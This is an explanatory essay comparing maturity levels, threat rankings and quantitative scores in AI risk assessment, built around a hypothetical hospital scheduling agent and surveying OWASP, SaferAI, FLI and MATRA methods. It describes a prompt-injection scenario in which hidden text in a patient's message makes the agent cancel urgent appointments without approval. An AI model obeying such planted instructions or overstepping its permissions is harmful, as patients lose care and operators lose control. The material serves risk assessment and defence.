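# Comparing maturity levels, threat rankings and quantitative scores in AI risk assessment

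## What kinds of result do AI risk assessments give?

AI risk assessment identifies how an AI system could cause harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be, so that someone can decide what to do about it. Assessors report their results in several forms. A maturity level grades how developed, consistent and well evidenced an organization's risk management practices are. A threat ranking puts kinds of threat in order of importance or sorts them into grades such as low, medium and high. A system score is a number, produced by a formula or a test, for one particular AI model, AI system or flaw in a system. The same manager often receives all three and is likely to mistake them for measures of the same thing.

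A hypothetical hospital runs an AI scheduling agent, a program built on a language model that reads patients' messages and books, moves and cancels appointments without human approval. An auditor puts the hospital at maturity level 2 of 3. A panel of specialists ranks prompt injection as its top threat. (Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants where an AI system will read it, worded so that the system obeys it as an instruction.) A testing firm scores a flaw in the agent at 7.1 out of 10. These results don't conflict, because the maturity level describes the hospital, the ranking compares threats, and the score describes a single flaw.

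They cannot conflict yet, because none of them is a complete statement. "Level 2", "top threat" and "7.1" leave out what the assessors looked at, which property they judged, on what scale and when. With the gaps filled, the results might run like this:

- In March 2026 the auditor judged how developed, consistent and well evidenced the hospital's AI risk management practices were, and placed them at level 2 on an ordered scale of three levels.
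- In June 2026 the panel put twelve kinds of threat to the hospital's AI systems in order of judged importance, with prompt injection first.
- In September 2026 the testing firm examined one flaw in the version of the agent then running, which lets hidden text in a patient's message trigger cancellations, and scored the flaw's severity at 7.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, using a formula that combines answers to fixed questions.

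All of these results can be true at once. If the supplier repairs the flaw in October, the score of 7.1 no longer describes the running agent, the maturity level stays the same, and the panel may still rank prompt injection first because other flaws of that kind remain. Two results conflict only if they disagree about the same property of the same object at the same time. For example, a second auditor might apply the same three-level model in the same month and arrive at level 3. The date is easy to overlook, but the US standards institute NIST warns in *Framing Risk* (2023) that a measurement early in a system's life may differ from a later one, and that laboratory results may differ from the risks that emerge in real use.

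### Risk and its parts

None of the completed statements gives a risk as safety standards define it. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same wording (European Commission, *Article 3*). NIST's definition is wider because it includes good consequences as well as bad ones.

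A hazard is a potential source of harm. At the hospital, the hazard is an agent that can cancel appointments and reads text from strangers. Severity is how bad the harm is, from an irritated phone call to a tumor that doctors find too late. Likelihood is the probability of the harm, and ISO/IEC split it into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. So likelihood here depends on how many urgent patients book through the agent, how often a malicious message gets through, and whether a receptionist spots the empty slot in time.

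Assessors confuse likelihood with severity. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that industry relies heavily on subjective ratings of both. They separate the two by asking how much damage follows if something goes wrong and what conditions make it more likely to go wrong. "System complexity" affects both answers, so they split it. They count the agent's autonomy toward severity, because failures do more damage when no human is watching, and the complexity of the underlying model toward likelihood.

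Likelihood labels also vary between assessments. *Risk Lexicon* (2021), from the UK product safety regulator OPSS, gives "very high" as an example label for probabilities above 50%. An example scale in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) reserves its top level, 5, for probabilities above 90%. An event with a 60% chance would be "very high" under the first example but below the top level in the second.

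A control is any action or means that removes a hazard or reduces a risk, such as a rule that a human must confirm every cancellation. ISO/IEC's term is "risk reduction measure". Residual risk is the risk left after the controls are in place. A result means something quite different depending on whether it describes the risk before or after controls, and older frameworks tended not to specify which. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 16 frameworks collected in November 2022. Only two mentioned residual risk or new risks that a control might create, both briefly.

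### What the numerals mean

Maturity levels, ranks and scores are all expressed as numerals, or as words that numerals could replace. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens explained why such numerals can differ in kind. He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and argued that we can find out what the numerals mean by asking how freely we could renumber everything without losing information. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates the principle that follows, which is to use only statistics that stay the same under any legitimate numbering.

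On a nominal scale, numbers serve only as names, like those on football shirts. If the hospital's specialists number their twelve threats 1 to 12 in a catalogue before ranking them, they can swap any two numbers without losing information. They can do little with the numbers except count the incidents under each one, find the most common threat (the mode), and test whether the kind of threat is associated with another category, such as department.

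An ordinal scale adds only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, and the hospital's maturity level is another. Any renumbering *x′* = *f*(*x*) preserves the meaning as long as *f* always increases. The median and percentiles still fall on the same items after such a change, but the mean may not. Suppose three departments are at levels 1, 2 and 3. The median and the mean are both 2, the level of the second department. If we renumber the levels 1, 2 and 10, the order is unchanged and the median is still the second department's level, but the mean is now about 4.3, which doesn't match any department's level.

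On an interval scale, equal differences between values represent equal differences in the property. The only permitted changes of scale are *x′* = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one example, where *a* is 1.8 and *b* is 32. Means, standard deviations and ordinary correlations are meaningful on an interval scale. Ratios are not, because they depend on which scale is used. The ratio of 20°C to 10°C is 2, but the ratio of the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68°F and 50°F, is 1.36.

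A ratio scale has a true zero, and the only permitted change is multiplication by a positive constant, *x′* = *ax*, as when converting feet to inches. All common statistics can be used, including the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), and "twice as much" becomes meaningful. The number of appointments that the agent wrongly cancels in a month is on a ratio scale. Any statistic permitted on a weaker scale is also permitted on a stronger one.

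The 7.1 is harder to classify because its decimal point makes it look like a measurement of temperature or length. Under Stevens's test for doubtful cases, a scale is not even an interval scale if its numbers still serve their purpose after being squared. Suppose the hospital uses flaw scores only to decide which flaw to repair first, and treats scores of 7.0 or higher as urgent. If it squared every score and the threshold, then divided them by ten, the 7.1 would become 5.04 and the threshold would become 4.9, but the repair queue would stay the same. Used this way, the score gives only ordinal information, whatever its formula may have been designed to do.

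Not everyone accepts that a scale's type should determine which statistics are used. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to statistical software that uses Stevens's categories as a guide, because this ignores both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, though he held that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. A weaker rule is enough for comparing risk assessments, and is hard to dispute: if a claim such as "twice as mature" depends on an arbitrary choice of numerals, it describes the numerals rather than the maturity being assessed.

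### Reliability and validity

Even a result on a well-understood scale can be wrong because the metric is unreliable or invalid. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) calls a metric reliable if it consistently gives the same value for an unchanged system, whoever does the measuring, and valid if it measures the construct, the property the assessors set out to capture.

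A maturity level can be reliable without being valid. For example, two auditors might assess a hospital using a checklist that mainly covers written policies. Both find a binder of policies and award level 2, but nobody on the wards has opened it. The level is reliable because the auditors agree, but it is not a valid measure of what staff actually do, though it may be a good measure of paperwork. A level is rarely valid without being reliable, because if one auditor awards level 1 and another awards level 3, the result mostly depends on who did the audit.

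Methods differ considerably in how repeatable their results are meant to be. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) presents a maturity model that builds on NIST's framework, and says that scoring takes a great degree of personal judgement. The model is meant to explain evaluations to an organization and help it improve, not to produce "objective" scores. It is therefore useful to a hospital that wants to do better next year, but its scores are a weak basis for comparing two hospitals.

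*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a method for rating how feasible each known attack technique is, on a scale from 0 to 3. Assessors inspect files and settings from a fixed snapshot of the software and score each security control, also from 0 to 3, against a written rubric. Fixed rules then turn those scores into feasibility levels, so the same control scores always give the same levels. The levels are ordinal. Huang and colleagues state that they are neither probabilities nor forecasts of how often incidents will happen, so a level of 3 does not mean that an attack is likely.

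Validity also suffers when assessors measure one object and report on another. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on audits that look at how the parts of an AI system work together. Many of the documents equated the model's performance with that of the system around it. In one audit, the auditors claimed to cover systems that classify melanomas but measured only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity (the share of real melanomas that it catches). Assessors at the hospital would make the same mistake if they tested the language model alone for prompt injection and reported the result as a score for the scheduling agent, which also works with a calendar, message filters and a receptionist.

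### Three results, and the one that readers expect

| Result | Object assessed | Property | Scale | Usual evidence | Decision served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity level | An organization or one of its units | How developed, consistent and well evidenced its risk management practices are | Ordinal | Documents, interviews, questionnaires | Which practices to improve next |
| Threat ranking | Kinds of threat to a named organization, sector or class of system | Judged importance | Ordinal | Expert judgement, incident records, catalogues of known attacks | Where to direct attention and money first |
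| System score | A particular AI model, AI system or flaw | Whatever the formula or test targets, such as the severity of a flaw | Depends on the method: often ordinal for a formula, ratio for a count or a success rate | Test runs, technical description | Whether to repair, release or buy |
| Risk estimate | A defined harm in a defined setting and period | Probability and size of the harm | Ratio | Incident frequencies, test results, models, structured expert judgement | Whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and what reducing it is worth |

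A risk estimate gives the likelihood of a defined harm over a defined period and how large that harm would be. For the hospital, it might be a 2% to 6% chance that, during 2027 and with current controls, malicious messages cause the agent to cancel urgent appointments for at least 20 patients before staff notice. Nobody in the invented case has produced such an estimate, but many readers mistake the other results for one.

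The maturity level does not specify a harm or a time period. The top-ranked threat could have a yearly probability of 50% or 0.1%, as long as the panel judged the other eleven threats less important. The 7.1 score measures how severe one flaw is, not how often anyone will try to exploit it. NIST points out that an inability to measure a risk does not make the risk either high or low, so a missing estimate is no reason to assume that the risk is low.

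Methods that explicitly assess risk often give grades too. In the workbook from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), users choose a severity level and a likelihood level for each scenario, and the tool converts the pair into a risk level. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* describes the simpler risk matrix, a grid of likelihood levels against severity levels. Assessors may multiply the two levels to get a weighted score, although multiplication isn't valid for ordinal levels.

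Results vary much more outside the table. Huang and colleagues compared eight existing approaches to AI security and listed eight different outputs: guidance, principles, governance documents, a risk matrix, a knowledge base, a scenario score, a severity score and a likelihood. Among the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, 53% produced quantitative metrics, 41% descriptive statements and 34% pass/fail or other discrete outcomes, with about three types of output per audit. The documents identified 33 different qualities to assess. These percentages are a poor guide to everyday practice because they come from a specialized corpus, and nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed or conceptualized an audit approach instead of applying an existing one.

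In 2022, the frameworks that Xia and colleagues mapped were closer to practice but no more uniform. Thirteen of the 16 set out a step-by-step procedure based on a questionnaire. The EU's assessment list used the answers to chart the risk level for each ethical principle. Canada's tool calculated risk and mitigation scores, then assigned an impact level. Ten others required no report and left the assessor with only the documented answers.

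The form of a result is therefore a poor guide to its type. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists several groups that publish scores or ratings for AI companies' safety frameworks, as well as a proposed rubric that grades such frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. Such a score may look just like the hospital's 7.1, but it measures a company's written policy, and assessors can produce it without running an AI system.

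## What does a maturity level say about an organization?

Maturity levels come from software engineering. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense needed a way to judge whether a contractor could deliver a large software project. It funded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which produced the Capability Maturity Model. Buyers could use the model to assess how a contractor worked before it had written the software. At the lowest of the model's five levels, a project's success depends on the individuals who happen to work on it. At level 2, managers plan and track projects well enough to repeat an earlier success. At level 3 the whole organization follows a documented process, and at levels 4 and 5 it measures that process and keeps improving it.

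Other fields have adopted maturity models, including cybersecurity, privacy and now AI. Critics have long complained that these models oversimplify and rest on thin evidence. *Evolving AI Risk Management* acknowledges this criticism and presents its own model.

### One level, or one for each practice

In a staged model, an organization has one overall level, which it reaches only by meeting every requirement for that level and all the levels below. In a continuous model, each practice area has its own level. The Capability Maturity Model was staged, and its successor, CMMI, came in both forms.

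Suppose the hospital's written policies and staff training each merit level 3, but its monitoring of running AI systems merits level 1. A strict staged model puts the hospital at level 1, while a continuous model gives it a profile of 3, 3 and 1. A second hospital that merits level 1 in all three areas gets the same staged level, though it has far more work to do. Unlike an average of separate levels, a staged level of 2 guarantees that an organization meets every level 2 requirement. This makes staged levels useful to a buyer comparing suppliers, but a manager deciding what to fix needs the profile.

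Many AI maturity models mix the two forms. *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) defines 24 dimensions, each with five levels from "latent" to "leading", based on interviews and focus groups with more than 90 specialists and practitioners. *Scoring & Implementation*, guidance from the UK environment department, Defra, has 17 dimensions and applies the staged rule inside each one. An organization that meets every level 3 criterion in a dimension but misses one at level 2 stays at level 1 in that dimension.

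### From practices to a score: the NIST-based model

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) presents a maturity model that scores an organization on 60 statements about what it does, such as regularly evaluating and documenting bias. The statements are based on the recommendations of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and describe actions that an outsider could verify, rather than claims like "our AI systems are fair". They fall under nine topics and three stages of a system's life: planning, building and deployment. A hospital that has not yet deployed its agent can skip the statements about monitoring it. An evaluator with little time can score the nine topics instead of the individual statements, or score the organization as a whole rather than each system.

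For each statement or topic, the evaluator makes three judgements, each of them low, medium or high:

- Coverage is how much of the recommended activity the organization carries out. A company that tests for security problems but not for unfairness covers only part of the topic "measuring risk".
- Robustness combines six ideals. The work should be regular, systematic, properly resourced, done by trained people, responsive to change, and shared across the main business units and senior management.
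- Input diversity is how many kinds of people contribute, inside and outside the organization.

A low counts as one point, a medium as two and a high as three. The total determines the score.

| Judgements on the three metrics | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three lows | 3 | 1 |
| One medium and two lows; two mediums and one low; or one high and two lows | 4–5 | 2 |
| Three mediums; one of each; one high and two mediums; or two highs and one low | 6–7 | 3 |
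| Two highs and one medium | 8 | 4 |
| Three highs | 9 | 5 |

Suppose the hospital tests its agent for booking errors and privacy leaks but not for prompt injection. An evaluator might rate this as medium coverage. Trained staff run the tests every month under a written procedure that management funds and reviews, so robustness is high. The hospital consults only its IT department, so input diversity is low. These ratings add up to six points, which gives a score of 3. If the hospital then starts consulting patients and nurses, and input diversity rises to medium, the total rises to seven points but the score is still 3. A real improvement can therefore leave the score unchanged, and two organizations with the same score may have quite different weaknesses.

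The arithmetic is exact, but it relies on inexact judgements. The designers demonstrated the model on public documents from two companies. They rated OpenAI's 1,200-word statement on safety from April 2023 low on coverage and robustness, because it addressed only two of NIST's risk areas and gave little detail on process. They rated Duolingo's 18-page standards for its English test high on coverage and found much stronger evidence of robustness. However, they noted that a detailed 27-page framework OpenAI published in December 2023 suggested very robust plans, though only for catastrophic risks. An evaluator's choice of documents can therefore change the result.

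The designers expected evaluators to vary widely in what they accept as evidence and how they weigh it, so they require evaluators to record the evidence and reasoning behind each score. Evaluators must also note whether they found evidence that a practice is absent or only found no evidence of it. Evaluators may still disagree, but readers can see where.

Evaluators can also average the scores by type of activity. Averaging ordinal scores is questionable, but the resulting profile can still be informative. For example, an organization that scores well on governance and poorly on measuring and managing risk may have policies that nobody carries out.

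### OWASP's two scales

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its guidance on software security, has published two maturity models for AI. The first, the AI Maturity Assessment of 2025, is based on OWASP's older model for secure software development, according to the project's description. It covers eight domains: responsible AI principles, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each domain has one stream of criteria for creating and promoting a practice and another for measuring and improving it.

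According to SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI*, levels run from 0 (no appreciable activity) to 3, and an organization reaches a level in a practice by answering yes to every yes/no question up to that level. A plus sign marks partial progress towards the next level, so if the hospital meets all the criteria for levels 1 and 2 in incident management and some of those for level 3, it is at 2+. Yes/no questions leave an assessor less discretion than the three graded judgements of the NIST-based model, but a yes can cover anything from a token effort to an excellent one.

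OWASP's second model appeared in June 2026 in OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, and concerns AI agents. Poireault (2026), in *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework*, describes its two scales. The first classifies the deployment in six types, from AT0, tools that staff adopt without approval, through assistants that a vendor fully controls (AT1) and agents that write and run code (AT4), to agents that the organization builds itself (AT5). The second grades governance:

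- Level 0: the organization does not recognize that agents bring risks of their own.
- Level 1: it runs pilot projects without defined limits on the agents' autonomy.
- Level 2: it has formal policies, a named owner and mandatory human involvement in high-impact decisions, but monitors only periodically.
- Level 3: it monitors continuously, can halt an agent, and has software that enforces its policies automatically.

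The organization finds the cell that matches the agent's type and the organization's governance level. Green means governance matches the deployment, yellow means the governance team may not see everything, and red means the agent needs more governance than the organization has. An organization in a red cell can add controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions until the existing controls are enough.

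Pairing a maturity level with a deployment type improves on the maturity level alone, because whether a practice is adequate depends on what the organization is running. But the deployment types are still a rough guide to danger. For example, a scheduling agent that its vendor fully controls would be AT1, the second-lowest type, whether it suggests times for routine check-ups or cancels chemotherapy appointments.

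OWASP's two scales both run from 0 to 3, but the same level has different requirements on each. The hospital could answer yes to every level 2 question in the general assessment and still fail to reach level 2 for agents, because its scheduling agent cancels appointments without human approval. The agent scale requires a human in the loop for high-impact decisions.

### Grades for AI developers

Outsiders also grade the companies that build the most capable models, mostly on what those companies publish. In December 2025, the non-profit SaferAI released *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment of twelve companies. A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. A later revised edition covers Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI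 and xAI.

SaferAI's researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions a practice gets 0% for it, and an exemplary commitment gets 100%. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged them to be and combined them into four dimensions that count for 25% each: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

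Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because of the criteria, which the researchers adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and describe as aspirational. A company that matched the highest score among the twelve companies on each criterion would still get only 54% overall. G42 came third with 24%, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

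Some of the weakest results concern risk tolerance, the most risk that a company is willing to accept. No company scored above 22% on setting one. All twelve scored 0% on stating it fully in numbers, as a severity and a probability. OpenAI, Meta and Magic scored 10% on the easier criterion of attaching probabilities to scenarios described in words, and the rest scored 0%. xAI put numbers on severity, at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

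Anthropic's 34% is the share of the available credit that the company earned for commitments in a document. It is not a 34% chance that its models are safe, nor does it imply a 66% chance of disaster. Three criteria on stating a risk tolerance make up 80% of 35% of 25% of the total, or 7 points in 100. A company that had scored nothing on them could gain all 7 by publishing a fully numerical tolerance, without changing how dangerous its models are. It would gain the same 7 points for tolerating a 20% yearly chance of disaster as for tolerating 0.1%, because the points depend on stating a limit, not on how low it is.

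Organizations with the same total score can also have different component scores. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16% overall, but xAI scored 22% for identifying risks and 5% for treating them, whereas NVIDIA scored 14% for each.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives companies letter grades. For its Summer 2026 edition, expert reviewers judged nine companies in six domains with a total of 37 indicators: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute matches letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F.

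Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, both with a C. Anthropic's domain grades were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, or 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. The published 2.66 is slightly higher, which is consistent with the institute taking an unweighted average of the domain scores before rounding them down to letters. The overall grades are also rounded down, so Anthropic gets a C+ even though 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3).

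Rounding down matters most near a grade boundary. xAI scored 0.65 and received an F because a D- requires 0.7. Its score is closer to Alibaba Cloud's 0.87, a D-, than to Mistral's 0.33, also an F. A year earlier, xAI scored 1.23 and received a D in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but the institute has since changed the number of indicators in the domains, so worse practice may not explain the whole drop.

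The index is also broader than a maturity level because it combines judgements of a company's governance and openness with judgements of the harms its products already cause. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. A hospital choosing a supplier could reasonably use the grade as one sign of how the company behaves, but would still have to test the product.

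### What the hospital's level 2 implies

The hospital's auditor awarded level 2 of 3 in March 2026. If the auditor used a staged model, a reader can infer that the hospital met every requirement for levels 1 and 2 and missed at least one for level 3. Depending on the model, meeting levels 1 and 2 might mean having a written AI policy, a named person responsible for it, a list of the hospital's AI systems, and logs that someone reviews occasionally. If the auditor used a continuous model and then summarized the results as a single level, a reader can infer less, because a level 3 in training may have offset a level 1 in monitoring.

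None of this shows how dangerous the scheduling agent is, because the auditor graded the hospital's practices, which may cover dozens of AI systems. Some maturity models exclude individual systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model*, for example, describes an organization's security program and explicitly does not measure the maturity of any single AI project. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 1,000 organizations in 20 industries, treat organizational and system-level maturity as separate parts of their model.

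The hospital's risk can change while its maturity level stays the same. Suppose the hospital replaces the agent with a program that can only send reminders. The policy, the named owner and the log reviews don't change, so the hospital stays at level 2, but malicious messages can no longer cancel anyone's appointment. If the hospital instead lets the agent adjust drug doses, the possible harm is much greater, but the level still stays the same, at least until the next audit. A level 1 clinic with a reminder program may face less risk from AI than a level 3 hospital with a dosing agent. Whether more mature organizations tend to have fewer incidents when they run similar systems is a separate, empirical question.

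### Who supplies the evidence

A maturity level also depends on how thoroughly the assessment was checked. *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), from the SANS Institute, a company that trains security professionals, is a 15-item questionnaire that takes about ten minutes. Under its instructions, users can place themselves no higher than stage 2 of 5 for any capability that they can describe but not support with a document, policy or metric. OWASP's general assessment has a light form, with interviews and a review of documents, and a detailed form, in which assessors check that the activities really happen. Both forms produce levels on the same scale, so a report that gives only the level doesn't show how much checking was done. Saleme's *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* similarly complains that OWASP's model for agents has no place to record who validated an organization's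 claim. A report can easily fix this by listing the assessor and the type of evidence next to the level.

Documents are better evidence than an executive's recollection, but a policy only proves that someone wrote down a rule. Suppose the hospital's policy requires a receptionist to review every urgent cancellation within an hour. Time-stamped reviews show that receptionists followed the rule on the days the auditor sampled. Software that blocks an urgent cancellation until a human confirms it is stronger evidence, and an auditor can test it by sending a fake request. An assessor who accepts the written policy may award the same level as one who insists on the software.

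An organization's practice can fall far short of its commitments. *Evolving AI Risk Management* cites a study of large companies in 2022, in which 76% reported AI ethics commitments, dedicated staff or public advocacy, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models and 2% reported keeping an incident log. SaferAI's researchers note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of a model's properties and test results), although it had committed to sharing such results. Conversely, a company with careful internal practice that publishes little will score lower than it deserves. Even an accurate assessment of a company's commitments can become outdated. Reviewers for the 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges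 even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Once a maturity level affects contracts or reputations, organizations have a reason to produce whatever the assessor counts. The designers of the NIST-based model concede that a company could score well while its systems keep causing harm, because the model grades processes, not results. They chose to grade processes because what counts as fair, for example, depends heavily on context. They also argue that direct measures of harm can be gamed too.

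### Levels as a guide to improvement

The case for maturity levels is much stronger when an organization uses them to improve itself. A test can show that the scheduling agent obeys hidden instructions, but it won't show that nobody was responsible for testing the agent before launch, or that the same will be true of the next agent. A maturity assessment can find these organizational faults. It also helps managers decide which improvements to make first. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that runs research centers for the government, provides a guide to its AI maturity model that covers answering the questions, drawing up an improvement plan and then repeating the assessment, with advice on moving from each level to the next. Disagreement between assessors matters less for this purpose, provided that the same people apply the same standard each time.

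Comparing an organization with its peers can also help. SaferAI's researchers calculated that a company could reach 54% by copying the best existing commitments. Their calculation also showed that each of those commitments was feasible for at least one competitor.

The order of steps in a maturity model doesn't suit every organization. Some models put written policy before practice, or place support from senior management near the end. In small companies the founder often supplies the motivation, and staff may follow sound practices long before anyone writes a policy, so these companies can score poorly on a model designed around a large corporation. The work also takes time, and *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment*, published by the security vendor Tripwire, warns that organizations underestimate the effort across technical, legal and business teams, and that engineers may see the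 extra reviews as a hindrance.

An organization can therefore waste a lot of effort by pursuing the next level for its own sake. If the hospital needs an annual AI report and automatic enforcement of human approval to reach level 3, both may count equally toward the level. But only automatic enforcement would stop a malicious message from cancelling a cancer patient's appointment, so the hospital should do that first, even if the report is easier to finish before the next audit.

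## What does a threat ranking say, and how is it made?

An organization that has improved its practices still has to decide which threats to deal with first. Some threat rankings come from a vote among practitioners. Others come from assessors who rate how likely and how damaging each threat is for a particular system, or from fixed rules that turn evidence about a system's defenses into grades.

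### A vote checked against incidents: OWASP's Top 10

In August 2026, OWASP published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). Hundreds of specialists contributed. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For the third, the project leaders also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the security vendor ReversingLabs. They built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which had enough detail. Practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

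The security vendor Invicti lists how each entry moved in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026):

| Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways its developer did not intend | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches people who should not see it | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model can do more than its task requires | 6 | 3 |
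| Supply chain | A model, dataset or program from outside is unsafe | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the training data or the model | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts money or computing capacity | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | False but credible output influences a decision or action | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Users extract instructions or other text meant to stay hidden | 7 | 8 |
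| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The store of text that the model searches has flaws | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

Prompt injection ranks first because of the vote. On incidents alone it would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low incident count to teams fighting prompt injection so hard that few clean examples reach a public database. That may be right, but a low count is also consistent with practitioners overrating the threat. Figures on how many attacks people attempt, or how often attacks succeed against undefended systems, would help distinguish these explanations. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record.

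Such gaps arise because the two sources measure different things. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, points out that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. A threat's place on the combined list reflects both. The project leaders gave the vote 75% of the weight and the incidents 25% because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data could wrongly override that consensus. That policy is reasonable, but a different split could produce a different order.

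The ranking also depends on the rule for combining the two sources. Suppose sensitive information disclosure came second in both the vote and the incident data. A weighted average of ranks would give it a score of 2. Prompt injection, which came first in the vote but eleventh or lower on incidents, would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 and lose first place. It could keep first place under another rule, such as one that averages shares of votes and incidents.

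### What the rise of excessive agency means

Excessive agency has three main causes: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. At a minimum, the hospital's scheduling agent has too much autonomy, because it can cancel a cancer patient's appointment without approval.

Excessive agency moved from sixth to third, overtaking supply chain risks, poisoning and improper output handling. Invicti reports that the vote and the incident data agreed on this ranking. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, another of ReversingLabs' interviewees, attributes the rise to a change in the applications. He says most were chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but agents with memory and access to other software had become the norm by 2026. This is plausible, but OWASP started using incident data in the same edition, so the new method may explain part of the rise.

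Excessive agency's three-place rise doesn't show how much more dangerous it has become, because one place can represent a large difference in risk or a tiny one. Invicti calls this the biggest climb, but unbounded consumption climbed four places. An entry can rise because the risk grew, because the risks above it shrank, or because voters changed their minds. Falls are just as ambiguous. Improper output handling dropped from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened the category, and Patel calls the drop "a relative move on a crowded list."

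Practitioners also disagree about what to do with the ranking. Steve Wilson, who co-led the project and works for a security company, argues that the hardest problems now lie outside the model (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*). He recommends read-only tools, narrow permissions and human approval for anything hard to reverse. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting agents would also limit their ability to find and close their own security gaps. A third-place ranking can't settle this dispute, which depends on how much harm agency causes and how much it prevents.

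### Likelihood and impact: MATRA

A general list takes no account of how a particular system works. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, adapt a NIST guide to risk assessment so that it does. Their method has four stages, which the hospital could apply like this:

1. **System analysis.** Assessors collect documents, code and settings, then draw a diagram of how data moves between programs, databases and outsiders. From this they list the assets that need protection, such as the appointment calendar.
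2. **Impact assessment.** They select threat sources that have a motive and a way in, and add accidents. For each asset, the hospital's managers judge the damage if it lost its confidentiality, its integrity (someone changes it wrongly) or its availability. They grade the damage low, moderate or high. One resulting scenario might be "urgent appointments wrongly cancelled", with high impact.
3. **Attack trees.** The scenario becomes the root of a tree. Below it are the objectives that an attacker must achieve, then the techniques for achieving each objective, then the specific routes that this system leaves open. Here the attacker has two objectives: the agent must obey a planted instruction, and the cancellation must go through.
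4. **Rating.** The assessors rate each route, combine the ratings into a likelihood for the scenario, and look up the risk in a matrix.

For each route, the assessors compare the attacker's capability with the skill it requires, which gives a "capability fit". They also judge how likely the route is to succeed against existing controls. A lookup table combines the two grades into one likelihood.

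Within an objective, the assessors take the highest likelihood, because an attacker will choose the easiest route. Across objectives, they take the lowest, because every objective must succeed. They then combine this likelihood with the impact:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very high (9) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
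| Low | Very low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

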